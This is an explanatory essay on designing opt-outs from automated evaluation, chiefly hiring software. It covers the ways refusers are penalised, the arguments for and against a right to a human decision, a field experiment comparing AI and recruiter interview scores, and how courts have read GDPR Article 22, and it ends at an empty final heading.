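# Designing opt-outs from automated evaluation that do not penalize those who refuse

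## What it means to refuse an automated evaluation

In automated evaluation, software scores, ranks or classifies a person, and the result affects a decision about that person. Employers use it to choose whom to interview, and lenders, schools and public bodies use it to sort borrowers, students and claimants. An opt-out is a person's refusal of such an evaluation before it happens, while staying in the process. Someone who opts out for any reason is a refuser, and moves from the automated route to a human route, in which people do the evaluating. Some laws grant a right of this kind, and some organisations offer an opt-out where no law requires it.

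People refuse for different reasons. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of a non-binding 2022 blueprint for AI policy, lists flawed results, bias, inaccessibility and inconvenience. Jeff Sepeta, one of several job applicants in a Wall Street Journal report by Te-Ping Chen, is an IT manager in Chicago who moves between short contracts. He feared that software would penalize him for short jobs that he could explain to a person.

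### From application to decision

Most hiring systems follow roughly the same sequence. A person applies, software turns the application into data, a model computes a score, the scores become a ranked list or a set of labels, and someone at the employer decides whom to interview. When an applicant opts out, the employer still has to decide whether to interview them but can't use the steps between the application and that decision, so it needs another way to evaluate the application.

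The application may be a CV, a form, a recorded interview or a conversation with a chatbot. Many employers also open with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the country, and software filters out anyone who gives a disqualifying answer. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not count the outcome of these "kill questions" as a decision. The ICO reasons in its *Key findings* on automated recruitment that such a filter enforces a fixed rule and weighs nothing about the candidate. Applicants who opt out of scoring would normally still have to answer these questions.

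The next step is parsing, which extracts usable facts from the application. ADP's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Notice* (2026) gives an unusually full account of Profile Relevance, a tool the payroll and recruitment software company offers to employers. The tool extracts past job titles, experience and skills from the résumé and the corresponding requirements from the job description, then converts both into a form that lets it calculate how closely they match. It scores experience, role and skills separately, then weights the three scores to produce a rating of excellent, good, fair or low match.

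Other tools score behaviour instead of documents. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the vendor pymetrics in which applicants played 12 or 16 short online games. For each client, the vendor trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random profiles in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". ADP's rating measures resemblance to a job description, and the pymetrics score measured resemblance to people the employer had already hired, so neither measures how well anyone does the job.

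The employer may then see a sorted list, a coloured label or only the names above a cut-off. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes the harshest version, in which an application that scores below a set threshold can be rejected before any recruiter has looked at it. ADP's tool has no cut-off, and every application stays visible.

Files that managers can see may still go unread. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues examined drew an average of 2,404 applications each, too many in their view for people to review by hand. Employers told the ICO that their hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and picked candidates manually. Yet the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-ranked candidates. Managers can therefore exercise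 real judgement about candidates at the top of the list but almost none about the rest, which matters a good deal for an applicant who reaches them without a score.

### Consent, opt-out, accommodation, review, withdrawal

Five arrangements are often confused in conversation and on application forms. They differ in timing, in whether software scores the person, and in where the person ends up.

| Arrangement | When it happens | Does software score the person? | Where the person ends up |
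|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Before the evaluation | Yes, if the person agrees | On the automated route |
| Opt-out | Before the evaluation | No | On the human route |
| Accommodation | Usually before, on request | Sometimes, in a changed form | In the process, with a changed evaluation |
| Review after the decision | After a result exists | Yes, already | In front of a person, with the result on file |
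| Withdrawal | At any point | No, or the score no longer matters | Out of the process |

Consent is permission, and an employer can ask for it without offering an alternative, turning away applicants who do not agree to be scored. Writing about medical and genetic research in *Informed Refusal*, the sociologist Benjamin (2016) points out that "informed consent" ties giving information to granting permission. Her counterpart, informed refusal, ties the same information to an expectation that people may well decline. An applicant who does nothing should get no score if the employer needs consent, but will get one if the employer only offers an opt-out. Algorithmic assessment was the default on the two recruitment platforms examined in Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, which fits the opt-out arrangement.

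Confusing an opt-out with a review after the decision is probably the most harmful mistake, because an employer can offer only the review and believe it has offered both. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) define an opt-out as a human evaluation from the outset and an appeal as a human re-review after a rejection. Using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, they class the opt-out as a form of "exit" and the appeal as a form of "voice".

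A review helps both sides, because applicants who pass the software never need one and the employer handles fewer cases. But the reviewer starts with a rejection already on file, and the interview places may be gone by the time anyone takes what the ICO calls "a second look". The review also comes too late for a person who objects to the scoring itself or to handing over the data it requires.

An accommodation is a change to an evaluation that a disabled person is legally entitled to request. It is based on need, whereas an opt-out is based on choice, and it may keep the software in place. An applicant given extra time on a timed game, for example, still gets a score. Niloy Ray, an employment lawyer quoted in the To Vima article, said that employers in the United States need not provide an alternative form of vetting unless a disability qualifies the applicant for one, which leaves the general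 opt-out largely to the employer's discretion. Using one checkbox for both requests causes problems. If it requires a medical reason, people without one cannot use it and people with one must disclose it. If it requires no reason, a blind applicant who ticks it may get a human reader for the CV but then face the same inaccessible test as everyone else at the next stage.

Withdrawal is the simplest of the five, and it is what a badly built opt-out becomes. When a recruitment system files people who refuse evaluation under "application incomplete", they have in effect withdrawn, though none of them meant to.

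### An employer with 1,000 applicants

In a hypothetical case, an employer has 100 interview places for 1,000 applicants, all of whom have passed the yes-or-no questions. The selection rate, the share of a group that moves to the next stage, is 10%. The employer's software scores applicants from 0 to 100, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, so roughly two-thirds score between 45 and 75. If the scores follow a bell curve and everyone agrees to be scored, the hundredth-best applicant scores about 79.

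Suppose 60 people refuse, leaving 940 with scores. If the refusers are as well qualified as everybody else and the human route treats them just as well, about six of them should reach an interview, give or take two or three by chance. If none does, the 940 share all 100 places, and their selection rate rises from 10% to 10.6%. Hardly anyone on the automated route would notice the difference, and the employer still fills its places, so the whole loss falls on the 60 refusers, who have no way of seeing it.

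### How a refuser loses out

Applicants who refuse an automated evaluation can lose out even if nobody thinks badly of them for refusing. Their file may go unread, the missing score may put it at the bottom of the ranking, or the human route may be slower or cost more. Someone may also hold the refusal against them.

Jennifer Maravegias, a laid-off project manager whose case opens the To Vima article, ticked a box on an application form to keep a machine from scanning it and heard nothing back. Her case proves little alone, since she had already been getting few replies, but the people Chen consulted thought that applicants who opt out generally risk being ignored. Employers have no duty to read every application they receive, and agreeing not to process one with software does not commit them to having a person read it. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School said that an applicant who refuses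 is "more or less guaranteed not to be looked at".

A blank score harms people who refuse even when the employer intends to read every application. In ADP's tool, a refuser stays in the recruiter's queue with "Not Available" in place of a rating. A recruiter who works down from the excellent matches has no obvious point at which to open that file. The harm may be greater if the software requires a number. If the employer in the example stores a blank as zero, each of its 60 refusers falls four standard deviations below the mean, below almost every applicant with a score.

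Delay and extra effort can also penalize people who refuse. Software can return a result within minutes, whereas a human reader may need days, and an employer that fills interview places as results come in could have few left by then. ADP's opt-out covers one job posting at a time, so a person applying for dozens of jobs must opt out dozens of times. Elsewhere, the human route may mean a phone queue, a longer form or a trip to an office. The most extreme case is having no human route. The White House document cites a Colorado unemployment system that required a smartphone to verify identity and had no human option readily available, which cut many people off from benefits.

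The remaining danger is adverse inference, the conclusion that someone who declined an evaluation has something to hide or would have done badly. Benjamin gives an example from outside hiring. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a pilot that used genetic ancestry tests and isotope analysis on asylum seekers, mainly East Africans, to check where they came from. The project's deputy director wrote that all samples would be voluntary, but the official protocol allowed a case owner to draw a negative inference about the credibility of an applicant who refused, provided that other compelling evidence pointed the same way and the refusal was not the primary reason for rejecting the claim. Benjamin argues that a choice with an automatic penalty on one side is coercion. The provisos do little to answer her, because a refusal could still count against the applicant. Even without such a protocol, a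 recruiter who sees "opted out" beside a name may guess that the CV is weak.

### What a meaningful opt-out provides

An opt-out is meaningful only if applicants know about it and can use it, and if using it leaves their prospects equal and carries no penalty.

People need clearer notice of an opt-out than a sentence somewhere in a privacy policy. The White House document calls for a brief, clear notice that is easy to find and includes instructions for opting out, and for organisations to check through user research that the notice works. The notice should also explain what happens after someone opts out. The wording Maravegias remembered described only what a machine would not do, so she had to guess the rest.

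Usability covers both the request to opt out and the process that follows. Under the same document, both should be timely and free of unreasonable burden, so a one-click refusal that leads to a three-week wait meets this standard only for the request.

Equal prospects means that an applicant with given qualifications has the same chance of an interview on either route. The two routes can still disagree about individuals, since a human reader and a scoring model will often judge a particular CV differently, and neither is always right. Equal prospects also does not set a quota. The six interviews in the example assume that refusers resemble the other applicants. If refusers are stronger or weaker, a fair human route will pass more or fewer of them.

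Whether refusal is penalized is a separate matter because it depends on how people judge the refusal itself, at this stage and later. An employer might read all 60 files carefully and still leave a note about the refusal that affects the interview or the next application. Zong and Matias, in *Data Refusal From Below*, treat cost as one of four facets common to every kind of refusal, and ask whether each kind can reduce or redistribute the penalties that refusers experience. An employer can do that far more easily than an applicant. Benjamin similarly argues that institutions should build in support for refusal, so that it does not depend on the courage of people who already have the most to lose.

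An opt-out can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others. The box that Maravegias ticked was easy to see and took a second to use, but it did not assure her that a person would read her application. ADP keeps refusers in the queue and labels them "Not Available", the same label it uses when a technical fault prevents a rating. Recruiters therefore cannot tell from the label alone who refused, which gives refusers some protection against adverse inference. Whether refusers have equal prospects depends on what each employer's recruiters do with unrated files.

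## Deciding whether people should be able to refuse

An organisation that offers an opt-out has to run a second kind of evaluation, with its own costs and mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what people who refuse gain from a human evaluation, and on whether some other safeguard would protect more people.

Legal scholars debate much of this as a question about the right to a human decision. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) makes the most thorough case against such a right. It considers accuracy, the interests of the person being judged, the quality of the reasoning and the wider effects on society, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right. Huq is writing about governments, which use software in bail and welfare cases, so his conclusions apply only partly to employers. He also argues that because people design every algorithm and choose its training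 data, a right to some human involvement, without specifying the stage, would add nothing. He takes the right to mean chiefly that a person steps in after the software has classified someone, so several of his objections count more against a review after the decision than against an opt-out.

### Dignity and the chance to be heard

The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, she argues that a person sentenced to life in prison, or denied coverage for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life. She thinks a decision made without such a person fails to show the respect owed to any human being. Better software would not resolve her objection, which she would make even if human experts agreed with every result.

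Huq doubts that human deciders show more respect in practice. Welfare offices and criminal courts handle cases in bulk, and a powerful stranger who dislikes a person may air and rank their flaws in moments. Some people may prefer a machine that does not judge them that way. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He adds that people who now wait years for a ruling might welcome an automated one.

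The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A recruiter who gives a CV a few seconds has not appreciated anything about the applicant's life, so Susienka's objection also applies to the hurried official Huq describes. Meeting it requires attention, which takes far more time and effort than a human signature. Her argument also rests on duties that come with particular roles, such as a judge's duty to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. An employer choosing 100 interviewees from 1,000 strangers has no such relationship with them, and a missed interview is a much smaller loss than prison. Her argument therefore only weakly supports an opt-out from CV screening. It strongly supports human decisions about custody or medical care, but an opt-out looks inadequate in those cases because people who are owed a human decision should not have to ask for one.

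The claim to be heard is more practical, because people often know things about their own case that the records leave out or get wrong. Huq cites an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. *From digital rights to international human rights* (Shany, 2023) lists people's inability to take part in the decision among the moral concerns behind the right, along with arbitrariness, weak accountability and replacing people with their "data shadows".

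Huq replies that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, in which case a person's other reasons cannot change the result. That is a fair point about someone seeking an exception to a benefit rule, but Taylor's problem was a false record, which matters under any rule. Hiring also seldom has a closed list of relevant facts. Even so, Taylor needed someone to review the result afterwards, because an opt-out would have helped her only if she had foreseen the error.

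### Unusual applicants and private data

Some people, like Jeff Sepeta with his short contracts, expect software to misjudge them. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) explains that this can happen because most data-driven rules have fixed inputs and cannot use a feature that was missing from the training data. A designer can add inputs, such as occupation in a lending model that already uses age and address, but cannot anticipate every circumstance that might matter.

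Huq would rather repair the tool than let individuals bypass it. Adding a missing relevant feature helps everyone, whereas opt-outs may delay the repair. Repair works for short contracts, which are common enough for a model to learn about. It works less well for rare combinations of circumstances, since the training data may contain no similar person. An opt-out suits people in that position only if they know they are unusual in a way that matters, and few applicants know which factors a model uses.

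Privacy is another reason to refuse, but how much privacy people gain by refusing depends on what the human alternative involves. If a recruiter reads the same CV that the software would have parsed, the applicant avoids a score but reveals just as much. Relying on individuals to protect their own data has also worked poorly. Huq cites research in which people valued their privacy differently depending on whether they were asked to sell it or pay for it, and accepted small immediate rewards in exchange for lasting harm. Some people who would object on reflection will never opt out.

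### Do people or software judge applicants better?

The most damaging objection to an opt-out is that human evaluators may be worse than automated ones. Huq's evidence comes mostly from criminal justice. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. In two studies he cites, probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to such arguments because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations as well as prediction. Huq's evidence is also hard to apply to hiring because his officials were adjusting a formula's output, while a recruiter assessing someone who has opted out starts without one.

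A field experiment gives much more direct evidence about hiring. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They told applicants that they had passed a first screening, then randomly assigned each a next step. A control group only had to click a link to confirm their interest. The researchers invited a small group to a live Zoom interview and everyone else to an asynchronous interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer present. The asynchronous invitations specified audio or video, and applicants learned whether AI or the hiring team would assess their answers.

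| Next step | Who would assess it | Applicants | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm interest | – | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview | – | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded audio | People | 653 | 44% |
| Recorded audio | AI | 643 | about 42% |
| Recorded video | People | 598 | about 39% |
| Recorded video | AI | 641 | about 36% |

Overall, 40% of those asked to record themselves did so, 53% fewer than in the control group. The live interview reduced continuation by 20%.

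The interview format drove people away, and the AI assessment had little to do with it. Completion was already 41 points below the control group's when applicants had to record only their voices and expected people to assess them. It was about three points lower still when applicants were told that AI would assess them, a difference that could be chance. Part of the 41-point gap reflects the effort of an interview compared with a click, so the live interview is a better comparison. Its 68% completion rate could be off by about nine points in either direction because the group was small, but it would still be well above 40%.

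A follow-up survey suggests why. The researchers showed 606 people, who had relevant skills and said they would apply for the jobs, an invitation either to record a video or to attend a live interview. Those invited to record a video expected more competition because they thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those invited to a live interview thought it had invited 21%. The video group also rated the process as less fair, giving it 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8 from the live interview group. They did not expect it to take more time or effort.

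The recorded interviews also put off strong candidates. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% of the control group continued, but only 44% of those asked to record themselves did. Men and women continued at similar rates in the control group, but women were five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. There was no similar pattern by race.

Participants in the experiment could not choose a human assessor and stay in the process. Those who left had to withdraw, so the results cannot show how many people would have used an opt-out. The results do suggest that few of those who left would have stayed if they could have chosen a human assessor but still had to be recorded.

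Avery and colleagues had a commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters score the same recorded interviews on the same criteria, with 1,019 applicants in the main sample. The tool used only written transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. An applicant who refused the tool to protect their privacy, and was assessed by a recruiter instead, would therefore have revealed more about themselves.

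About a year after the applications, the researchers looked for the applicants on LinkedIn and found around 80% of them. About 44% of people with an average score had a new job or role, compared with about 51% of those whose AI score was one standard deviation above average and about 48% of those whose recruiter score was one standard deviation above average. When the researchers put both scores into one model, the recruiters' score added almost nothing to the prediction. AI scores also better predicted which unemployed applicants found work and which applicants held a senior post.

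These results favour the software, but not overwhelmingly. On the two outcomes the researchers registered in advance, a new job and a move out of unemployment, the gap between the AI and the recruiters was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The clearest gap was in seniority, an outcome they added later. The AI score alone explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a job also doesn't show that someone does it well. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the interview platform at the time, so a high score may partly predict how similar software rated the same person elsewhere.

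The AI tool and the recruiters also favoured different people. Compared with the recruiters, the tool scored women about 0.19 standard deviations higher and men 0.15 lower. It scored under-represented racial minorities, who were mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, 0.21 higher. Men made up 59% of the people assessed, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the tool's. Minority applicants made up 32% of the people assessed, 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the tool's. The recruiters' top quarter was closer to the make-up of the pool, but nobody knows how ability was distributed, so we can't tell from these figures which assessor was biased. Refusing can still change a person's chances, because a woman who moved from this tool to these recruiters would, on average, have dropped in the ranking.

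The recruiters' scores for later answers closely followed their scores for the first, nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, and their judgements became less predictive as the day went on. An employer could reduce some of these weaknesses by having different people score different answers and by limiting how many interviews each person assesses in a day. The study is therefore evidence against a casually run human route more than against human evaluation in general. It also covers only people who completed a recorded interview, who may differ from those who would refuse one.

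### Who uses the exit, and who stays behind

To use an opt-out, people have to notice a problem, understand it and take a risk. Huq expects that wealth, knowledge and social class will predict who appeals against a machine's decision, and the same probably applies to who refuses one. If the human route is better than the automated one, it may become a perk. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege", citing premium human legal representation for the well off and human content moderation review for a select few. People who refuse automation on principle or out of a mistaken fear end up worse off if the human route is worse.

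If few people opt out, those who remain also gain little. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example have changed careers, and that the software wrongly halves their chance of an interview from 10% to 5%. As a group they lose about five interviews. If ten of them opt out and human reviewers treat them fairly, those ten can expect one interview between them instead of half of one, so the opt-out recovers half an interview of the five lost. The employer can now also say that anyone who disliked the software was free to avoid it.

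Defenders may answer that refusals discourage the use of bad tools. An employer that sees a third of its applicants refuse learns that many of them object to the tool, and maintaining a human route keeps some of its staff practised at evaluating people. Huq himself allows that individual reviews might help to reveal wider faults when combined with audits. But refusals are a poor measure of accuracy. In the survey by Avery and colleagues, people objected to competition and unfairness, which they could imagine, but they had no way of knowing whether the scores were accurate.

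Testing the tool finds errors more directly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes that people affected by an algorithm should have a right to test it. Because software applies the same procedure in thousands of cases, a tester can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score rises from 0.73 to above a threshold of 0.80, a more exact test than most human judgements allow. One person's test can also lead to a correction that helps everyone the tool scores, including people who never thought of opting out. Huq similarly wants to replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that avoids flawed training data and meets common industry standards of performance. He admits that the details need more work, and a loose industry standard would offer little protection.

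An organisation can test its software and also offer an opt-out, but both draw on the same money and staff. An employer that has the resources for only one should test the software, because most applicants will still be assessed by it.

### The alternatives to an opt-out

Laws differ in how they define the right to a human decision. According to Shany, some versions ban certain automated decisions, while others let people opt out or appeal. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European form of the right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, and proposes involving people before, after and above the individual decision instead.

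Human review for everyone spares people from having to ask for it, but the reviewer sees the software's answer first. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to recommend whether the state should approve, deny or modify unemployment claims. A human referee would review every recommendation, and the state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed would only have to sign, while one who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites research showing that people may rely too heavily on software even when they formally have the final say. A weak reviewer adds little, so universal review is worth having when reviewers have time to form their own view, though that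 time uses up much of the saving that made automation attractive.

Having a person review a decision afterwards costs less than letting people refuse automated evaluation in advance. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank that automatically refuses a loan on its website but lets the customer phone to have a person reconsider. This works better for lending than for hiring, because the bank can still make the loan a week later. It also suits people like Taylor, who could not have predicted the error. Kaminski and Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for an individual right of this kind in addition to general regulation of the tools.

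Huq replies that reviewers will also reverse some correct decisions, and that people with weak cases will appeal too. He considers limiting appeals to people who narrowly missed the threshold, but still expects new errors. A good explanation would make reviews more useful by pointing people to something they can dispute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act provides for an explanation in many high-risk cases, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

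A ban on the tool protects everyone, including people who never learn that software would have scored them. Huq accepts that some tools should not be used at all, because the data are inadequate, the decision requires moral judgement, or there is no sound measure of what the software is supposed to predict. If no available measure tracks some employees' job performance, he writes, employers should stop evaluating those employees by machine. By the same reasoning, an employer should find out whether resemblance to current staff predicts good work before using software that scores applicants on it.

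Banning a tool that works can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. People then chose where to look and found such pipes at a far lower rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which discusses the option of not using AI, also warns that human decision-makers can be biased, inconsistent and opaque.

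Combined evaluation uses two assessments of everyone, one by a person and one by software, each made without knowledge of the other's result. In simulations, combined screening has done best. The experiment by Avery and colleagues gives it less support, because the recruiters' interview scores added little once the AI score was known. An automated CV score did add something, which suggests that a second assessment is most useful when it draws on different evidence. Combining scores can correct some mistakes by both people and software, but it does not help anyone who objects to being scored by software or to supplying the data.

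### Choosing between them

An organisation can work through the options in this order:

1. Find out whether the tool predicts something that matters to the decision, and whether it does so for the different groups of people it will score. If nobody can show this, do not use it. An opt-out would protect only those who took it.
2. If the decision turns on moral judgement, or could cost someone their liberty or essential medical care, have a person make it in every case. Software may supply information, but the person needs enough time to disagree with it.
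3. If the tool passes the first test and the stakes are lower, compare it with human evaluation and with a combination of the two, using the same applicants. Choose combined evaluation as the default if it does better by enough to justify the cost.
4. Offer an opt-out from that default if some people have reasons to refuse that a later correction cannot meet, such as an objection to the data collection or circumstances that the tool cannot take in. The human route must give them equal prospects. If it cannot yet do so, improve it before inviting anyone to use it, and if the format is what puts people off, change the format for everyone.
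5. Add a review after the decision wherever errors may surprise people and the organisation can still put them right. In hiring, this means holding back some interview places until the reviews are finished.

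## Deciding which decisions are covered: the experience of GDPR Article 22

An organisation that offers an opt-out has to specify which decisions it covers. An opt-out from every use of software would include spam filters and interview calendars, but if it covered only decisions made with no human involvement, the organisation could easily avoid it by having someone press a button at the end.

European lawmakers have been trying to define which automated decisions to regulate since the 1990s. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. The article works more like a ban with exceptions than like the opt-out it is sometimes taken for. Most of its safeguards apply only after the decision.

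### What Article 22 covers

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what Article 22 means. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case after the credit agency involved, the court identified three conditions that must all hold for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

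The GDPR does not define a decision, and the EU Court of Justice has read the word broadly enough to include a calculated score. A legal effect is fairly easy to recognise, as when a public body stops someone's benefits. Article 22 also covers decisions that "similarly significantly" affect a person, and these are harder to identify. A recital, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The article therefore clearly protects an applicant whom software rejects before anyone has read the application.

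It is less certain whether Article 22 covers decisions that do less harm. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The case went ahead on the basis that this was an automated decision, but the court ruled on the explanation she should have received, not on how serious the effect had to be. Austria's Supreme Court has asked the CJEU about an even milder harm. CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU's top court to clarify rules* describes a retailer that refused some customers payment by invoice or instalments but let them pay in other ways. The retailer, the online shop Universal Versand, used software that made the refusals automatically from credit ratings, according to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores* (2025).

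A hiring tool can move an applicant from the first page of a list to the twentieth without rejecting anyone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts that the order in which people see things may sometimes count as a decision under Article 22. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) concern the systems that online platforms use to recommend content, and the board does not rule out that showing someone particular content could be such a decision, notably where the consequences are serious.

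Even when all three conditions hold, an organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A solely automated decision can be based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

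Employers have most reason to want the contract exception. In guidelines revised in 2018, EU regulators accept that a popular employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The employer in the earlier example has a weaker case, because reading 1,000 CVs at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or roughly a week's work for two recruiters.

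An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that national laws authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same safeguards, which amount to a review after the decision. Before the decision, Article 22 only lets people withhold explicit consent, and it does not specify how the organisation must treat those who do.

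### A ban, or a right that people must invoke

Article 22 is based on Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. That article required member states to give everyone the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated traits such as their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. It had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, but none for consent.

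Few people used the right, and courts rarely applied it. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, attribute poor compliance with the Directive in general to its low fines. They cite the French regulator, which in 2017 fined Facebook €150,000, the maximum it could, for tracking users for advertising.

The GDPR brought much larger fines but kept the old wording, which gives people a "right" not to be subject to these decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether people had to invoke this right or whether it banned the decisions unless an exception applied. If people had to invoke it, software could decide about anyone who had not objected. Suppose an employer's software would reject 900 of 1,000 applicants and 20 of those 900 would object. A ban would protect all 900, but a right to object would protect only the 20.

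Supporters of the narrower reading could point to a sister law on data protection in policing. Its *Article 11 Automated individual decision-making* (2020) requires member states to ensure that such decisions are "prohibited" unless a law authorises them. Supporters could argue that the EU's legislators would have used similar wording in Article 22 if they had wanted a ban. Supporters of the broader reading could reply that a right to object would make the consent exception almost pointless, since no organisation would need explicit consent if it could proceed whenever people did not object, and that people cannot object to decisions they do not know about.

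The CJEU settled the dispute for the EU in the SCHUFA case, holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and that an organisation can breach it even if no individual has invoked it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission likewise tells the public, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, that the processing Article 22 covers is permitted only under one of the exceptions.

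An employer subject to EU law cannot make solely automated rejections lawful by adding an opt-out box. An applicant who leaves the box unticked has not given explicit consent, and Article 22's other two exceptions do not depend on whether the applicant ticks it.

### When a human step counts

The word "solely" gives organisations a way around the ban. If a person makes the final decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant also loses its safeguards. The easiest way to use this loophole is to have someone approve whatever the software recommends. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a decision that an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case. He adds that many of the risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly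 automated decisions. Article 22 may therefore cover one decision but not another that looks much the same to the person affected.

Adding a nominal human step is not supposed to exempt a decision from Article 22. A commentary on the SCHUFA case published by Mondaq explains that a bank employee's involvement exempts a loan decision only if the employee really reflects on it, so a "pretended" intervention is not enough. Applicants usually see only the result, which makes it hard to prove whether the employee reflected on the decision.

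Courts in Amsterdam had to decide whether decisions were solely automated in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Several Uber drivers had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud. Uber replied that a specialist team had investigated, and in 2021 a district court accepted that the decisions were not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It concluded that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, and noted that Uber had not made clear how qualified its reviewers were. In Ola's case, the district court had already found that software made deductions from drivers' earnings without human involvement. The appeal court also required Ola to explain how it used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers' work.

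The Uber ruling matters to employers because Uber had to produce the evidence. An employer that relies on human review would need records of what its reviewers looked at and how they reached their decisions. A policy stating that a recruiter reviews every recommendation would not be enough.

In a later case, the Dutch regulator found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer reviews were too low, and had permanently deactivated those whose reviews stayed low, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while they were locked out. The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The fine, which also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly, is about 5,500 times what Facebook paid in France in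 2017. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

#### What SCHUFA changed

Uber ran the software and locked out the drivers itself, whereas in the SCHUFA case one company calculated a score and another used it. A woman known in the judgment as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

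If the court had accepted SCHUFA's defence that it had made no decision, OQ could have ended up with no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU prevented this by holding that calculating the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

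After the SCHUFA judgment, putting a person between the score and the outcome no longer guarantees that Article 22 does not apply. Whether it applies depends more on what happens to people with poor scores than on how carefully someone chooses among those with good ones. Suppose a vendor scores 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 200 files closely and picks 100 people to interview. The recruiter has exercised real judgement over those 200, but the other 800 are rejected because of their scores, and nobody has opened their files. On the court's reasoning, the score has probably determined the outcome for those 800, even though a person approved the final list. The ICO's finding that managers were unlikely to look at lower-ranked candidates suggests that many employers work this way.

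The ruling still leaves it unclear when a score counts as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was not obvious that a SCHUFA score was one, and that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders used it. The same hiring score could therefore be a decision at an employer that uses it as a cut-off but only information at one that reads every file, and a vendor may not know which kind of client it has. The judges also did not quantify how strongly a client must rely on the score, so an employer that rejects 85% of its low scorers cannot tell from the judgment whether its score is a decision.

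### What people receive when they ask

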